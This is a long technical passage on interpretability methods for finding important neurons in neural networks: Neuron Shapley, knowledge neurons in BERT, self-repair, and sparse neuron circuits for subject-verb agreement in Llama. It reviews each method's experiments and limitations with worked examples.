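*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that better statistics won't solve the deepest problem, which is that several explanations can fit the same evidence equally well. Its minimal example is the OR gate described earlier, where either of two duplicate neurons is enough to reproduce the output. To describe the network accurately, we have to name both neurons, but a preference for small explanations allows only one and doesn't determine which.

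Patching settles the question. Setting either neuron to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output, and an explanation that names only the other neuron fails to predict the change. This works because the example is small enough that we can see which interventions will distinguish the candidates. In a large network, where a backup may operate only in some contexts, finding the right interventions is an open problem.

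## Neuron Shapley: sharing credit among neurons that work together

Ablating neurons one at a time misses neurons that duplicate each other, and a large network has too many combinations of neurons to ablate them all. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) score each neuron by how much switching it on changes the network's performance, averaged over all possible orders of switching on the neurons one by one. Lloyd Shapley introduced this average in 1953 as a fair way to divide a cooperative game's winnings among its players. *Analysing Neural Network Topologies* (2019) had already used it to decide which neurons to prune, and Ghorbani and Zou made it practical for large image classifiers.

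### The formula and its axioms

Let N be the set of all n neurons, and let V(S) be the network's performance when only the neurons in S work normally. Ghorbani and Zou fix every other neuron at its average output (mean ablation) and don't retrain the network. The Shapley value of neuron i is

φ_i = (1/n) Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n−1, |S|)

where C(n−1, |S|) is the number of sets of that size that leave out neuron i. The formula averages the gain from adding the neuron to sets of each size, and then averages over the sizes, which all count equally. V can be any measure of the network, such as its overall accuracy or its accuracy on one class.

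Only this formula satisfies all four of the following axioms:

- A neuron that never changes V, whichever other neurons are on, scores 0.
- Two neurons that have the same effect on every set have the same score.
- If V is the sum of two measures, a neuron's score is the sum of its scores on each.
- The scores of all the neurons add up to V(N) − V(∅), the performance that the neurons add together.

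The last axiom, efficiency, singles out the Shapley value. The loss from ablating one neuron in the intact network, V(N) − V(N∖{i}), satisfies only the other three.

To prove uniqueness, Ghorbani and Zou follow Shapley and start with measures that equal 1 if every neuron in some set R is on, and 0 otherwise. Under the axioms, each neuron in R must get a score of 1/|R|. Every possible V is a weighted sum of such measures, so the additivity axiom determines all the scores.

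### Two duplicates

In the earlier example, n1 and n2 both equal A, and n3 equals B. Let V(S) be the number of bits left in the output when we zero the neurons outside the set S. If the next layer takes A from the larger of n1 and n2, then n1 adds 1 bit in the half of all orders where it comes before n2, and nothing in the other half. Its Shapley value is therefore 0.5, as is n2's.

| Neuron | Loss when ablated alone, A from the larger | Shapley value, A from the larger | Shapley value, A from the smaller | Shapley value, A from n2 only |
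|---|---|---|---|---|
| n1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| n2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| n3 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.469 |

The last column is a real advance on the rankings by information, because the idle duplicate gets no credit. But the two columns before it are identical, although the first describes an OR gate and the second an AND gate. An explanation should distinguish these cases, and the Shapley value can't, because it averages away the order in which the credit arrived. The interaction between the two neurons does distinguish them:

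V({n1, n2}) − V({n1}) − V({n2}) + V(∅)

This is −1 if either neuron is enough and +1 if the network needs both.

### Estimating the scores of 17,216 filters

Ghorbani and Zou mainly studied an Inception-v3 model trained on ImageNet photographs. They treated each of its 17,216 convolutional filters as one neuron. There are 2^17,216 sets of filters, too many to test, so they estimated the scores.

Neuron Shapley starts from the intact network and ablates the filters one at a time in a random order. The drop in accuracy after each ablation is one sample of that filter's contribution. The average of a filter's samples over many orders is an unbiased estimate of its Shapley value, because ablating filters in one order passes through the same sets of active filters as switching them on in the reverse order.

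Ablating about 10% of Inception-v3's filters at random is enough to break the network, and ablating more makes little further difference. The procedure therefore stops once accuracy falls below a threshold and gives the remaining filters in that order a contribution of 0. This early truncation skips more than 90% of the evaluations.

The other saving comes from a bandit algorithm, so called after a gambler deciding which slot machines to keep playing. Ghorbani and Zou mainly wanted to know which filters were in the top 100, so precise scores for the rest would have been wasted effort. After t samples, a filter's true score lies, with probability at least 1 − δ, within

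√(2 ln(2/δ) · variance / t) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(t − 1))

of its average so far, where the variance is that of its samples. If this range lies entirely above or below the current 100th-highest score, the filter needs no more samples. The algorithm keeps sampling the filters whose range still contains that score, apart from a small tolerance. On a smaller network, the bandit needed only 8.7% as many samples as the plain method, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.988.

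Computing the Inception-v3 scores still took 21 hours on 100 machines. Ghorbani and Zou report about 45 million forward passes, but they also report using 3,000 orders, with fewer than 1,500 ablations in most of them, which suggests about 4.5 million evaluations, each on a batch of 128 images. Even with this much computation, the error bound is loose. With δ = 0.1, its second term is 0.0023 after 3,000 samples, more than fifty times the average filter's score of 0.74/17,216. The bound is tight enough to confirm that the leading filters score far above the rest, but not to determine which filters rank near 100th. Ghorbani and Zou consider it pessimistic, and the close agreement on the smaller network supports their view.

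### Removing the top filters

They computed the scores on half of ImageNet's validation images and tested the ablations on the other half.

| Filters ablated in Inception-v3 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| 20 at random | No change |
| Top 10 by Shapley value | 38% |
| Top 20 by Shapley value | 8% |
| Top 30 by Shapley value | Chance level |

Neuron conductance, a gradient-based ranking, needed about twice as many filters to bring accuracy down to chance.

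These 30 filters are necessary as a set, but far from sufficient. A network that breaks when it loses a random tenth of its filters would hardly work with only 30. Random removal is also too weak a baseline. Many of the top 100 filters are in the early layers, which have few filters each and feed all the later layers, but twenty filters drawn at random from the whole network will usually include none from the first few layers.

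Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2020), in *Shapley Values as a Principled Metric for Structured Network Pruning*, made a fairer comparison by pruning each layer separately, lowest scores first. In VGG16, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, test loss rose by an average of 0.31 with Shapley values and 0.48 with random removal. With four other rankings, based on weights, activity or gradients, it rose by between 0.47 and 0.56, so none was much better than random removal. The Shapley ranking is therefore informative within layers too.

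For single classes, Ghorbani and Zou used the network's detection rate for the class as V and excluded the 20% of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy. Ablating the top 40 remaining filters for carousels, zebras, police vans or dumbbells sharply reduced detection of that class while largely preserving overall accuracy. For carousels, ablating the top 10 filters reduced detection to 20% and the top 20 to 8%, compared with 64% and 40% when filters were ranked by conductance. Each class had only 25 test images, so one image changes the detection rate by 4 percentage points, but these gaps are large. One of the important filters for dumbbells responds to people with visible arms, presumably because dumbbells are often photographed with someone lifting them. Excluding the filters that contribute most to overall accuracy keeps the list specific to the class, but omits any widely used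 filters on which the class depends.

The fairness experiment used SqueezeNet, a smaller network with 2,976 filters, trained to classify celebrities' faces by gender. It was 98.0% accurate on celebrities but only 54.7% accurate on Black women in a separate collection balanced by race and gender. Ghorbani and Zou used accuracy on that collection as V and ablated the filters with the most negative Shapley scores. Accuracy for Black women rose to 81.9%, and average accuracy rose from 84.9% to 91.7%. Ablating filters ranked by conductance raised average accuracy only to 88.7% and required removing 105 filters, many more than with the Shapley ranking.

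It is less clear that the ablated filters were "unfair". If the four groups count equally, the 27.2-point gain for Black women accounts for the whole 6.8-point rise in average accuracy, and since accuracy for white women also rose substantially, accuracy for men must have fallen by about as much. One would expect this if the ablation made the network more likely to answer "woman". The ablation may still be a useful repair, but the filters may have shifted the balance between the two answers rather than encoding anything specific to Black women's faces.

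### A fair share is not a short list

The Shapley value measures influence, so duplicate neurons can both score highly. In the example, a researcher who keeps the two highest-scoring neurons gets n1 and n2, at 0.5 each, and loses B. With three copies of A, each would score 0.33 and rank below n3. With ten, each would score 0.1, and a short list might leave out A altogether, although the network would depend on it as much as before.

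Ghorbani and Zou found signs of this dilution when they trained a second SqueezeNet with dropout, which encourages duplication. Its scores were closer to zero, and it still worked after they ablated almost half its filters, starting with the lowest-scoring. But ablating the 30 highest-scoring filters was enough to ruin its performance, so dropout had not spread importance evenly.

*Shapley values for feature selection* (2021) uses toy counterexamples to argue that the axioms may work against the purpose of selecting variables. A simple remedy is to filter the list. *Unsupervised Features Ranking via Coalitional Game Theory for Categorical Data* (2022) repeatedly selects the variable with the highest Shapley value and discards any that share more than a chosen number of bits with those already selected. Here this correctly selects n1 and n3. The list is short and informative, but a reader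 would wrongly expect ablating n1 alone to change the output.

*MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) replaces the average over sets with the minimum, so a neuron counts only if it adds something to every set. This would wrongly drop both n1 and n2, as ablating them one at a time does. The paper's theorem also assumes that a variable which adds nothing to some set adds nothing to any larger one. A network that takes the smaller of n1 and n2 violates this assumption, since n1 adds nothing alone but adds 1 bit once n2 is on. The minimum is then 0 for both neurons, even though both are indispensable.

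### Heavily damaged networks

The scores weight all set sizes equally, so for Inception-v3 about nine tenths of the weight falls on networks missing more than 10% of their filters, which can barely classify anything. Accuracy collapses over roughly the first 1,700 ablations, and the scores divide that loss among the filters. A high score therefore means that a filter helps keep a randomly damaged network working, which may not be its role in an intact network.

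In the toy model from McGrath and colleagues, a backup component acts only if the main one fails, and each gets half the credit. Giving the backup half is reasonable when we want to know what the network can fall back on, but wrong when we want to know how it made this prediction.

There are good replies. Some damage to the network is unavoidable, because an experimenter who never ablates n1 and n2 together will miss both. Truncation treats contributions in the most damaged networks as zero, so noise from them has little effect. Ancona and colleagues add that the score has a definite meaning, which is the expected rise in loss when a unit is removed after a random set of others has been removed. According to Zheng and Raskutti, averaging over many contexts makes the scores stable when variables are correlated.

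Ancona and colleagues also defend the method with a four-unit network that computes the larger of two numbers. One unit is useless, two are equally useful, and one matters more. Of the methods they compared, only Shapley values ranked the units correctly, with scores of 0, 6.25, 6.25 and 37.5. But ablating the units one at a time gives the same order, with losses of 0, 2.08, 2.08 and 29.17. The example is therefore a good argument against using gradients or weight sizes, but it gives no reason to average over damaged networks.

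None of these replies justifies giving every set size equal weight. *Feature Importance* (2023) questions why the axioms should refer to all submodels. In *WeightedSHAP*, Kwon and Zou (2022) trace the equal weights to the efficiency axiom, which fixes the total of the scores, and point out that a ranking doesn't need a fixed total. (Zou also co-wrote *Neuron Shapley*.) In simple linear models, they found that equal weights sometimes ranked the less influential of two inputs first, more often when the inputs were strongly correlated. They propose learning the weights from data. Their experiments scored inputs, not neurons, but their argument about the axiom applies to both.

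### The choice of performance measure

A filter's score depends on V. Ghorbani and Zou wanted to find the filters exploited by adversarial attacks, which make a network misclassify an image through changes too small to notice. They defined V as the attacker's success rate minus accuracy on clean images. The resulting scores had a rank correlation of only 0.3 with the scores for ordinary accuracy. Ablating the top 16 filters cut the attacker's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1% and lowered accuracy on clean images by 7 points, though an attacker who knew about the ablation could still succeed.

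By the additivity axiom, a unit's score for overall accuracy is the average of its scores for individual images, so positive and negative scores can cancel. Ancona and colleagues found units with large positive scores on some images and large negative ones on others, so they ranked units by the average plus twice the standard deviation, which gave better results for pruning. To explain one prediction, a researcher would have to compute the scores for that prediction.

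### Newer estimates

In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) do compute scores for individual predictions, and they damage the network much less. Their method, COAR, ablates a random 5% or 10% of the network's components and records the margin by which the correct class leads or trails its nearest rival. A linear regression over many such runs gives each component a score, and the scores of the intact components add up to a prediction of the margin.

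In a ResNet-50 with 22,720 filters, COAR used 100,000 runs, and its predictions for new ablations had a correlation of 0.65 with the actual margins. Scores from ablating filters one at a time reached 0.34. COAR's predictions still leave more than half the variance unexplained, some of it probably due to interactions between filters that no sum can capture.

Ablating fewer components keeps the tested networks closer to the real one, but duplicates nearly drop out of the ranking again. With 5% of components ablated, n2 is missing in only one run in twenty, so COAR would give n1 a score of about 0.05 bits instead of 0.5.

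Estimating interactions avoids this compromise. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) fits decision trees to a model's outputs under random masks and extracts the combinations that matter most. Formulas then convert the fitted trees into Shapley values and into the interaction that separates "either is enough" from "both are needed". The method needs about a tenth as many runs as its predecessor. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, it let the researchers prune more attention heads than a linear model without interactions did. But their four main test sets had at most 512 inputs per example. At their highest sampling rate, 8n log₂ n runs for n inputs, the 442,368 neurons of Qwen3-8B would require about 66 million runs.

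*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) reduces the computation differently, by fitting only the part of V that changes sign when every neuron that is on is turned off and every neuron that is off is turned on. The rest of V cancels out of the Shapley formula, so there is no need to estimate it. For language models, though, any method that treats neurons separately soon requires a lot of computation. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses gradients because even masking each neuron once would take too much computation.

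In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) learn a single ordering of the components instead of dividing credit among them. At each training step, they pick a random number k, leave roughly the top k components intact and move the others towards their activations on a different input. Gradient descent then adjusts the ordering so that the intact components preserve the original answer. They trained the ordering for 5,000 steps on the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B, scoring each neuron separately at each token. A version that ranks connections between larger components leads a public benchmark for locating circuits, with a score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the next entry.

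This objective suits neuron selection better than fair division does. In the example, n1 and n3 together preserve the whole output, but n1 and n2 do not, so the best ordering puts n3 second and the duplicate last. Gradient descent may not find that ordering, because exact duplicates start with equal scores and may receive equal updates.

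## Knowledge neurons: whether a few neurons hold a fact

A language model that completes "The capital of Ireland is" with "Dublin" must get the answer from its weights, because the prompt doesn't contain it. If a handful of neurons supplied each fact, an explanation could name them, and an engineer could correct a wrong fact by editing them. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) argued that something close to this happens in BERT. Later work supports the finding that such neurons influence the answer, but casts doubt on whether they hold the fact.

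Knowledge neurons are hidden units of MLP blocks, unlike the BERT "neurons" in the work on probes. The idea is based on an analogy between an MLP block and a memory. A neuron's incoming weights act as a key, because the neuron becomes active when the residual stream matches them. Its outgoing weights are the value, which the neuron adds to the stream. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, trace the analogy to Geva and colleagues, who found keys that respond to shallow patterns, such as periods of time ending in the letter "a". Dai and colleagues went further and proposed that the values include facts.

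### Attribution and the paraphrase filter

The version of BERT they studied has 12 MLP blocks of 3,072 neurons each, or 36,864 in all. BERT's training taught it to fill in blanks, so each test is a sentence with the answer missing, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". Dai and colleagues used 27,738 facts covering 34 relations, such as capital and place of birth, with an average of 8.63 phrasings per relation. They chose the neurons for each fact in three steps:

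1. For each phrasing, they gave every neuron at the blank an attribution score by integrated gradients, which adds up the gradient of the correct answer's probability as the neuron's activation rises from 0 to its normal value.
2. They kept the neurons that scored more than 20% of the highest score for that phrasing.
3. Of these, they kept the neurons that passed the second step in more than 70% of the phrasings.

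The last step is a paraphrase filter, which keeps neurons that still score highly when the sentence is reworded. This should remove neurons that scored highly on one sentence because they respond to a particular word, or because the grammar requires a noun in the blank, and leave those for the fact itself.

Dai and colleagues started at 70% for each relation, then raised or lowered the threshold by 5 percentage points at a time until the relation's facts had between two and five neurons on average. The overall average was 4.13 neurons per fact, about 0.01% of the model's neurons. Because they fixed the range in advance, this average isn't evidence that BERT stores a fact in about four neurons.

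The filter also can't remove neurons that respond to something all the phrasings have in common. Every sentence about Ireland's capital has the same subject, asks for a city, and has the same answer. A neuron that promotes the word "Dublin" in many contexts would pass, and so would one that responds to questions about any country's capital. BERT may also use partly different neurons for different phrasings, and the filter discards those even though they contributed to one of the predictions. The remaining neurons are the ones that several predictions share, so they may not fully explain any single prediction.

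The search also covered only the position of the blank, so it could not find a neuron that retrieves the capital at the word "Ireland" for attention to carry to the blank. Niu and colleagues describe a rival account by Meng and colleagues, in which an MLP block in the middle layers recalls the fact and attention near the top copies it to the output. Dai and colleagues found most of their neurons in the topmost layers, where one would expect to find neurons that write the answer, wherever the model had retrieved it.

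### Suppressing and amplifying the neurons

Dai and colleagues tested the neurons causally by setting their activations to zero or doubling them. As a baseline, they ran the same selection procedure using each neuron's activation instead of its attribution score.

| | Knowledge neurons | Neurons chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Neurons in common, two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
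| Neurons in common, two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in the correct answer's probability, neurons zeroed | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Change in the correct answer's probability, neurons doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |

Attribution clearly finds more influential neurons than activation does. Two facts with different relations share almost half of the neurons chosen by activation, so many of these neurons are probably active on most sentences. Choosing by activation is therefore an easy baseline to beat.

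The changes in probability are relative, so they are smaller than they may look. If BERT gave "Dublin" a probability of 60%, a 29% reduction would leave 43%. "Dublin" would still be the top answer unless one other answer had most of the remaining probability.

The suppression test is also not fully independent of how the neurons were selected. The paper's attribution score for a neuron equals the fall in the correct answer's probability when that neuron alone is set to zero, apart from the error of approximating the integral in 20 steps. Dai and colleagues therefore selected neurons whose removal lowers the probability, and then tested them by removing them. The test still adds some information, because it removes several neurons together and their combined effect may differ from the sum of their separate effects. Doubling the activations is a more independent check, since the score doesn't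 depend on what happens above the normal activation.

They also tested the neurons on new text collected with Bing. The fact's neurons had an average activation of 0.485 in sentences that contained both the subject and the answer, with the answer blanked out. The average was 0.019 in sentences that contained the subject but had a random word blanked out, and −0.018 in random sentences. For Ireland's capital, the sentences that activated the neurons most described Dublin as the capital, while those that activated them least mentioned Dublin and Ireland without saying that Dublin is the capital.

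This is good evidence that the neurons respond to the relation. It is weaker evidence that they respond to the particular fact, because a neuron for capitals in general would show the same pattern. A better comparison would use sentences about other countries' capitals. (Some of the example sentences have average activations as low as −0.59. BERT's activation function, the GELU, never goes below about −0.17, so these figures presumably measure the neurons before that function.)

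### Rewriting and erasing

If a neuron's outgoing weights store the answer to a factual question, changing them should change the model's answer. Dai and colleagues sampled ten known facts for each relation and picked a random replacement for each answer, such as another city. From the vector that each of the fact's neurons adds to the stream, they subtracted the word vector of the old answer, then added eight times the word vector of the new one. BERT's answer changed in 48.5% of cases, and the replacement became its top prediction in 34.4%. The same edit to an equal number of random neurons changed 4.7% of answers and never produced the intended one.

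The random neurons are a poor control because editing the outgoing vector of a neuron that is inactive on the sentence has no effect, whatever the neuron's usual role. Any strongly active neuron would carry the new answer into the residual stream. Editing the neurons chosen by activation would have shown whether knowledge neurons are special in this respect. The experiment shows that editing knowledge neurons is an effective way to insert a new answer, but not that the old answer came from them.

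In the erasing experiment, Dai and colleagues took the 20 neurons that appeared most often among a relation's facts and set their outgoing vectors to zero. They measured the effect by perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean probability of the correct answer.

| Erased relation | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Increase for other relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 | 2,996 | 1.1% |
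| Citizenship | 28.0 | 38.3 | 4.2% |
| Occupation | 2,279 | 5,202 | 4.3% |
| Work location | 58 | 140 | 10.1% |

The best feature of this result is that the damage is selective, but "erasing" is too strong a word. For work location, the average probability of the correct answer fell from 1 in 58 to 1 in 140, so about 41% of it remained. For citizenship, 73% remained. For birthplaces, the average probability was only 1 in 1,450 before the erasure, so there was little knowledge to erase.

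### The same method finds grammar

Niu and colleagues applied the same procedure to grammar. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses". The correct determiner replaced the fact's answer, and the noun replaced the fact's subject. They extracted 283 distinct combinations of determiner and noun from 1,000 sentence pairs, and computed attribution scores with the same 20% and 70% thresholds.

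The method worked as well as it had for facts. One neuron in layer 10 scored high for both "this" and "that", and one in layer 9 scored high for both "these" and "those". Suppressing these neurons changed the probabilities of words that express number.

The paraphrase filter keeps neurons for whatever a group of prompts has in common, which was a fact in the original experiment and grammatical number here. It was supposed to remove neurons for grammar, but keeping them in this case doesn't mean it failed. Both facts and grammar could depend on MLP neurons, so the result doesn't refute the claim about facts. It does undermine the step from finding a few neurons to concluding that they store knowledge, since the same procedure produces a short list of neurons for agreement between determiners and nouns.

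Niu and colleagues also propose a measure of localisation that needs no threshold. They scale the attribution scores for each of n prompts to a list of length 1 and put the lists side by side in a matrix. If σ₁ is the matrix's largest singular value, the measure is

R² = (σ₁² − 1) / (n − 1)

This measure is 1 if all the prompts have the same pattern of scores and 0 if the patterns are at right angles. For two prompts with positive scores, it is the cosine of the angle between their patterns. For example, the patterns (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.6) have one strong neuron in common and give 0.64. This avoids adjusting thresholds until a few neurons remain, but it measures how consistent the pattern is across prompts, not how concentrated it is in a few neurons, so a fact spread evenly over all 36,864 neurons would score 1 if the pattern were the same for every prompt.

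The more damaging result is that changing the activations of the selected neurons had only a limited effect on which word BERT preferred. It mainly shifted the probabilities, which fits the 29% reduction that Dai and colleagues found. Niu and colleagues add that the patterns the method locates also reflect superficial cues, such as how often words occur together.

Niu and colleagues' last argument is about what it means to know something. Someone who learns that Ottawa is the capital of Canada can also say what Canada's capital is, and someone who knows that dentists treat toothache knows that they treat tooth pain. They therefore test whether an edited fact also changes in the reverse direction and with synonyms. ROME, a method by Meng and colleagues that edits the weights of an MLP block, failed both tests. Yao and colleagues had earlier found a similar weakness. Edits carried over to a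 rephrased question about 90% of the time, but to a question that required a further inference only about 50% of the time. If an edit changes the university someone attended, for instance, the model's answer about the city where that person studied should also change.

These tests are demanding, because a model could store the two directions of a fact separately, and a one-way edit would then change only one of them. ROME also changes a whole matrix of weights, so its failure is little evidence about the four or so neurons that Dai and colleagues selected. But if a model stores a fact in several places, the neurons that affect one phrasing of it don't hold the fact in the ordinary sense.

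Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP blocks store "token expression patterns", which make certain words more likely in certain contexts. The evidence still supports the causal part of the original claim, that the selected neurons affect the probability of the correct answer more than other active neurons do. But it does not support the further claim that the neurons contain the fact, or that the model would lack the fact without them.

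### Contributions that add up

Suppressing a few neurons may leave an answer in place for at least two reasons. One is that many sources may support the answer at once. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of" and found that several distinct and independent mechanisms each contribute to the answer, and that their contributions add up in favour of the correct one.

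Each neuron can look unimportant even when the neurons' effects simply add up. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and its probability for the correct one is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the correct answer's score minus the other answer's score. Eight neurons each add 1 to d, which is 5 when all eight are intact.

| Neurons ablated | Lead of the correct answer | Probability of the correct answer |
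|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 1 | 4 | 98.2% |
| 4 | 1 | 73.1% |
| 5 | 0 | 50.0% |
| 6 | −1 | 26.9% |
| 8 | −3 | 4.7% |

Ablating any one neuron lowers the probability by 1.1 percentage points, and an attribution score based on the probability would give each neuron the same small value. Ablating all eight lowers the probability by 94.6 points. Shapley values would divide this drop equally and give each neuron 11.8 points, more than ten times the effect of ablating it alone. An experimenter can avoid part of the problem by measuring the lead instead of the probability, because each ablation then lowers the result by exactly 1.

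Any four of these eight neurons are also enough for the correct answer, which still leads by 1 when the other four are ablated. There are 70 such sets of four. A list of one set would correctly name neurons that the model uses, and those neurons would be sufficient, but the model could still give the answer with all four ablated.

### Self-repair

The other reason is self-repair, in which later layers compensate for an ablated one. McGrath and colleagues observed this after ablating an attention layer. They found it even in models trained without dropout, a technique that favors networks with backups. Ablating a layer affected only a small number of later layers, so the compensation was localized rather than a general adjustment of the whole network.

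Because of self-repair, the measured effect of a single ablation is smaller than the ablated part's contribution. In the example with eight neurons, suppose that later layers restore 70% of what an ablation removes, roughly the share that McGrath and colleagues measured in the middle layers. Ablating one neuron then lowers the lead by 0.3 instead of 1, and the probability by 0.2 percentage points. Measuring the lead no longer solves the problem, because later layers have already restored part of it.

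Compensation affects the choice of knowledge neurons as well as the test. Dai and colleagues' attribution score reflects everything between the neuron and the output, including any compensation, so a neuron with a good backup has a low score and may miss the 20% threshold. The procedure also keeps only neurons with high positive scores. This excludes neurons that lower the probability of the correct answer, even though they may explain why suppressing the selected neurons has so little effect. McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers in a different kind of model, so their results don't show how often single neurons in BERT have backups.

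An experimenter can measure the repair by ablating the neuron twice, once letting the later layers respond as usual and once holding them at their original activations. In the example, the lead falls by 0.3 in the first run and by 1 in the second, so the repair is 0.7. The second run alone wouldn't be enough, because it also blocks any influence the neuron normally has through later layers. A neuron that affects the prediction only through those layers would appear to have no effect.

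### Fact recall in newer models

BERT is small and old, so its neurons may be a poor guide to how current models recall facts. Recent studies of larger models also find that recall is spread out. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg used repeated patching to find a minimal set of layers that a model needs to get from its representation of a person or place to one of that entity's attributes. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B, these layers often weren't adjacent. The experiment identifies layers, not neurons, but its result is hard to reconcile with a fact being stored only in a few neurons in the top layers.

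Shone and Dunlap list three common objections to explaining models by their neurons, one of which is that facts are spread over many neurons. They agree that an experimenter usually has to change many neurons before the model gets a fact wrong. But they argue that these neurons are still interpretable, because they generally represent concepts related to the fact. In their account, the model recalls a fact through several paths, and each path can be interpreted.

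Unlike Dai and colleagues, they look at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, neuron 2,760 of layer 28 adds "John" both when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron is active does not include the name.

The "John" neuron illustrates the difference between expressing a fact and holding it. It could pass a paraphrase filter for both facts, since every phrasing of either question has the same answer. It would also look specific to each fact in a comparison of random pairs, because two facts with different relations seldom have the same answer. But the neuron doesn't connect the Gospel with its author. Something earlier in the network has to make that connection and activate the neuron, and an explanation that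 named only the neuron would leave out that earlier part.

A selection rule also has to handle negative activations correctly. This neuron promotes "John" when its activation is negative, because the fixed vector it multiplies points away from the name. Dai and colleagues' baseline ranks neurons by activation, so it would put this neuron near the bottom of the list for both facts. Their attribution score would avoid this problem because it multiplies the negative activation by a gradient that is also negative, which gives a positive score.

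If Shone and Dunlap are right, a short list of neurons can show which related concepts a model used to recall a fact, even when ablating the whole list changes nothing. A reader still can't conclude from the list that the model needed those particular neurons. Relatedness is also a loose standard, because many neurons in a large model have some connection with religion or common first names. The share of related neurons on the list therefore means more when it is well above the share among randomly chosen active neurons.

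The same distinction matters to anyone who wants a model to forget something. In a companion study of open models, Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they examined for "unlearning" hazardous cybersecurity knowledge appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. The example with eight neurons shows how a wrong answer can make knowledge seem removed when some of it remains. Ablating six of the neurons puts the rival answer ahead, but the other two still support the correct one.

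## Subject-verb agreement: a small set of neurons that reproduces a behaviour

Dai and colleagues lowered a fact's probability by suppressing about four neurons, but they didn't test whether a small set of neurons could produce an answer with all the others ablated. Arora and colleagues ran that test in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, using a simpler behaviour, subject-verb agreement.

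The model was the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons. Given "The athlete that the managers like", it should continue with "does" and not "do". To do this, it has to use the number of "athlete", even though the plural "managers" is closer to the verb. Each input x has a partner x′ in which only the number of the subject differs. In this example, x′ is "The athletes that the managers like", which should be followed by "do". The measured output m is the model's score (logit) for the correct verb minus its score for the other form.

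The sentences come from a benchmark in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, by Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025). The benchmark has four sentence types, from plain subjects ("The parents") to subjects followed by a prepositional phrase ("The secretaries near the cars"). For each type, Arora and colleagues chose neurons using 300 pairs and tested those neurons on 40 other pairs. They counted a neuron as a separate candidate at each token, so a six-token prompt has about 2.75 million candidates.

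### Integrated gradients and RelP

The first scoring method was integrated gradients, which Dai and colleagues had also used. This version starts from the neuron's activation on the partner sentence instead of from zero:

score(v) = (v(x) − v(x′)) · (1/n) Σ_i ∂m/∂v, with v set to v(x′) + (i/n)(v(x) − v(x′))

The computation has four steps:

1. Run the model on x and x′ and record the activations.
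2. Run it on x again with v set to each of n = 10 evenly spaced values between v(x′) and v(x), and compute the gradient each time.
3. Average the ten gradients and multiply by v(x) − v(x′).
4. Average the result over the 300 pairs.

For a single neuron, this gives the effect of patching it, apart from the error of using only ten steps. Scoring neurons one at a time would be as slow as patching, so Marks and colleagues score all the neurons in a layer together. This is possible because neurons in the same layer don't depend on each other.

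The second method, RelP (relevance patching), needs only one backward pass. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, developed it at the same time as Arora and colleagues. It replaces the averaged gradient with a coefficient from a simplified copy of the model:

1. Run the model on x and x′ as usual.
2. Hold three things constant at their values on x: the attention weights, the number by which each normalisation step divides the residual stream, and the factor σ(z) in Llama's activation function, z·σ(z).
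3. Compute the gradient of m in this simplified model, halving it wherever the MLP multiplies two signals together.
4. Multiply each neuron's gradient by v(x) − v(x′), and average over the pairs.

The halving prevents double counting. If a neuron multiplies 2 by 3, the output is 6, but multiplying each input by its gradient and adding the results gives 2·3 + 3·2 = 12. Halving that gives 6, so the total score stays the same from layer to layer.

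Integrated gradients and RelP can both detect duplicate neurons that a plain gradient misses. Suppose the output is n1 + n2, capped at 1, and both neurons are 1 on x and 0 on x′. On x the sum is 2, so a small change in either neuron has no effect, and the plain gradient gives both a score of 0. Integrated gradients moves the two neurons together from 0 to 1. The sum reaches the cap halfway, so the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the rest, and each neuron scores about 0.5. RelP would hold the ratio of output to input constant at 1/2 and also give each neuron 0.5.

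Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with real patching on 100 pairs of sentences. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, RelP's scores correlated with the patching effects at 0.956, compared with 0.006 for plain gradient scores. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs. The MLP scores were for whole outputs, so they don't show how accurate RelP is for single neurons.

With either method, Arora and colleagues then kept the k neurons with the highest scores.

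### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let C be the selected set, M the whole model, and ∅ the model with every candidate neuron ablated. C̄ stands for all the candidates except those in C. If m(C) is the average of m over the test sentences when only the neurons in C keep their activations, then

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(C̄) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

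A perfect set has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Suppose the correct verb scores 4 higher than the incorrect verb in the whole model, 0.5 higher with every candidate ablated, and 3.8 higher with only C intact. Faithfulness is then (3.8 − 0.5)/(4 − 0.5) = 0.94.

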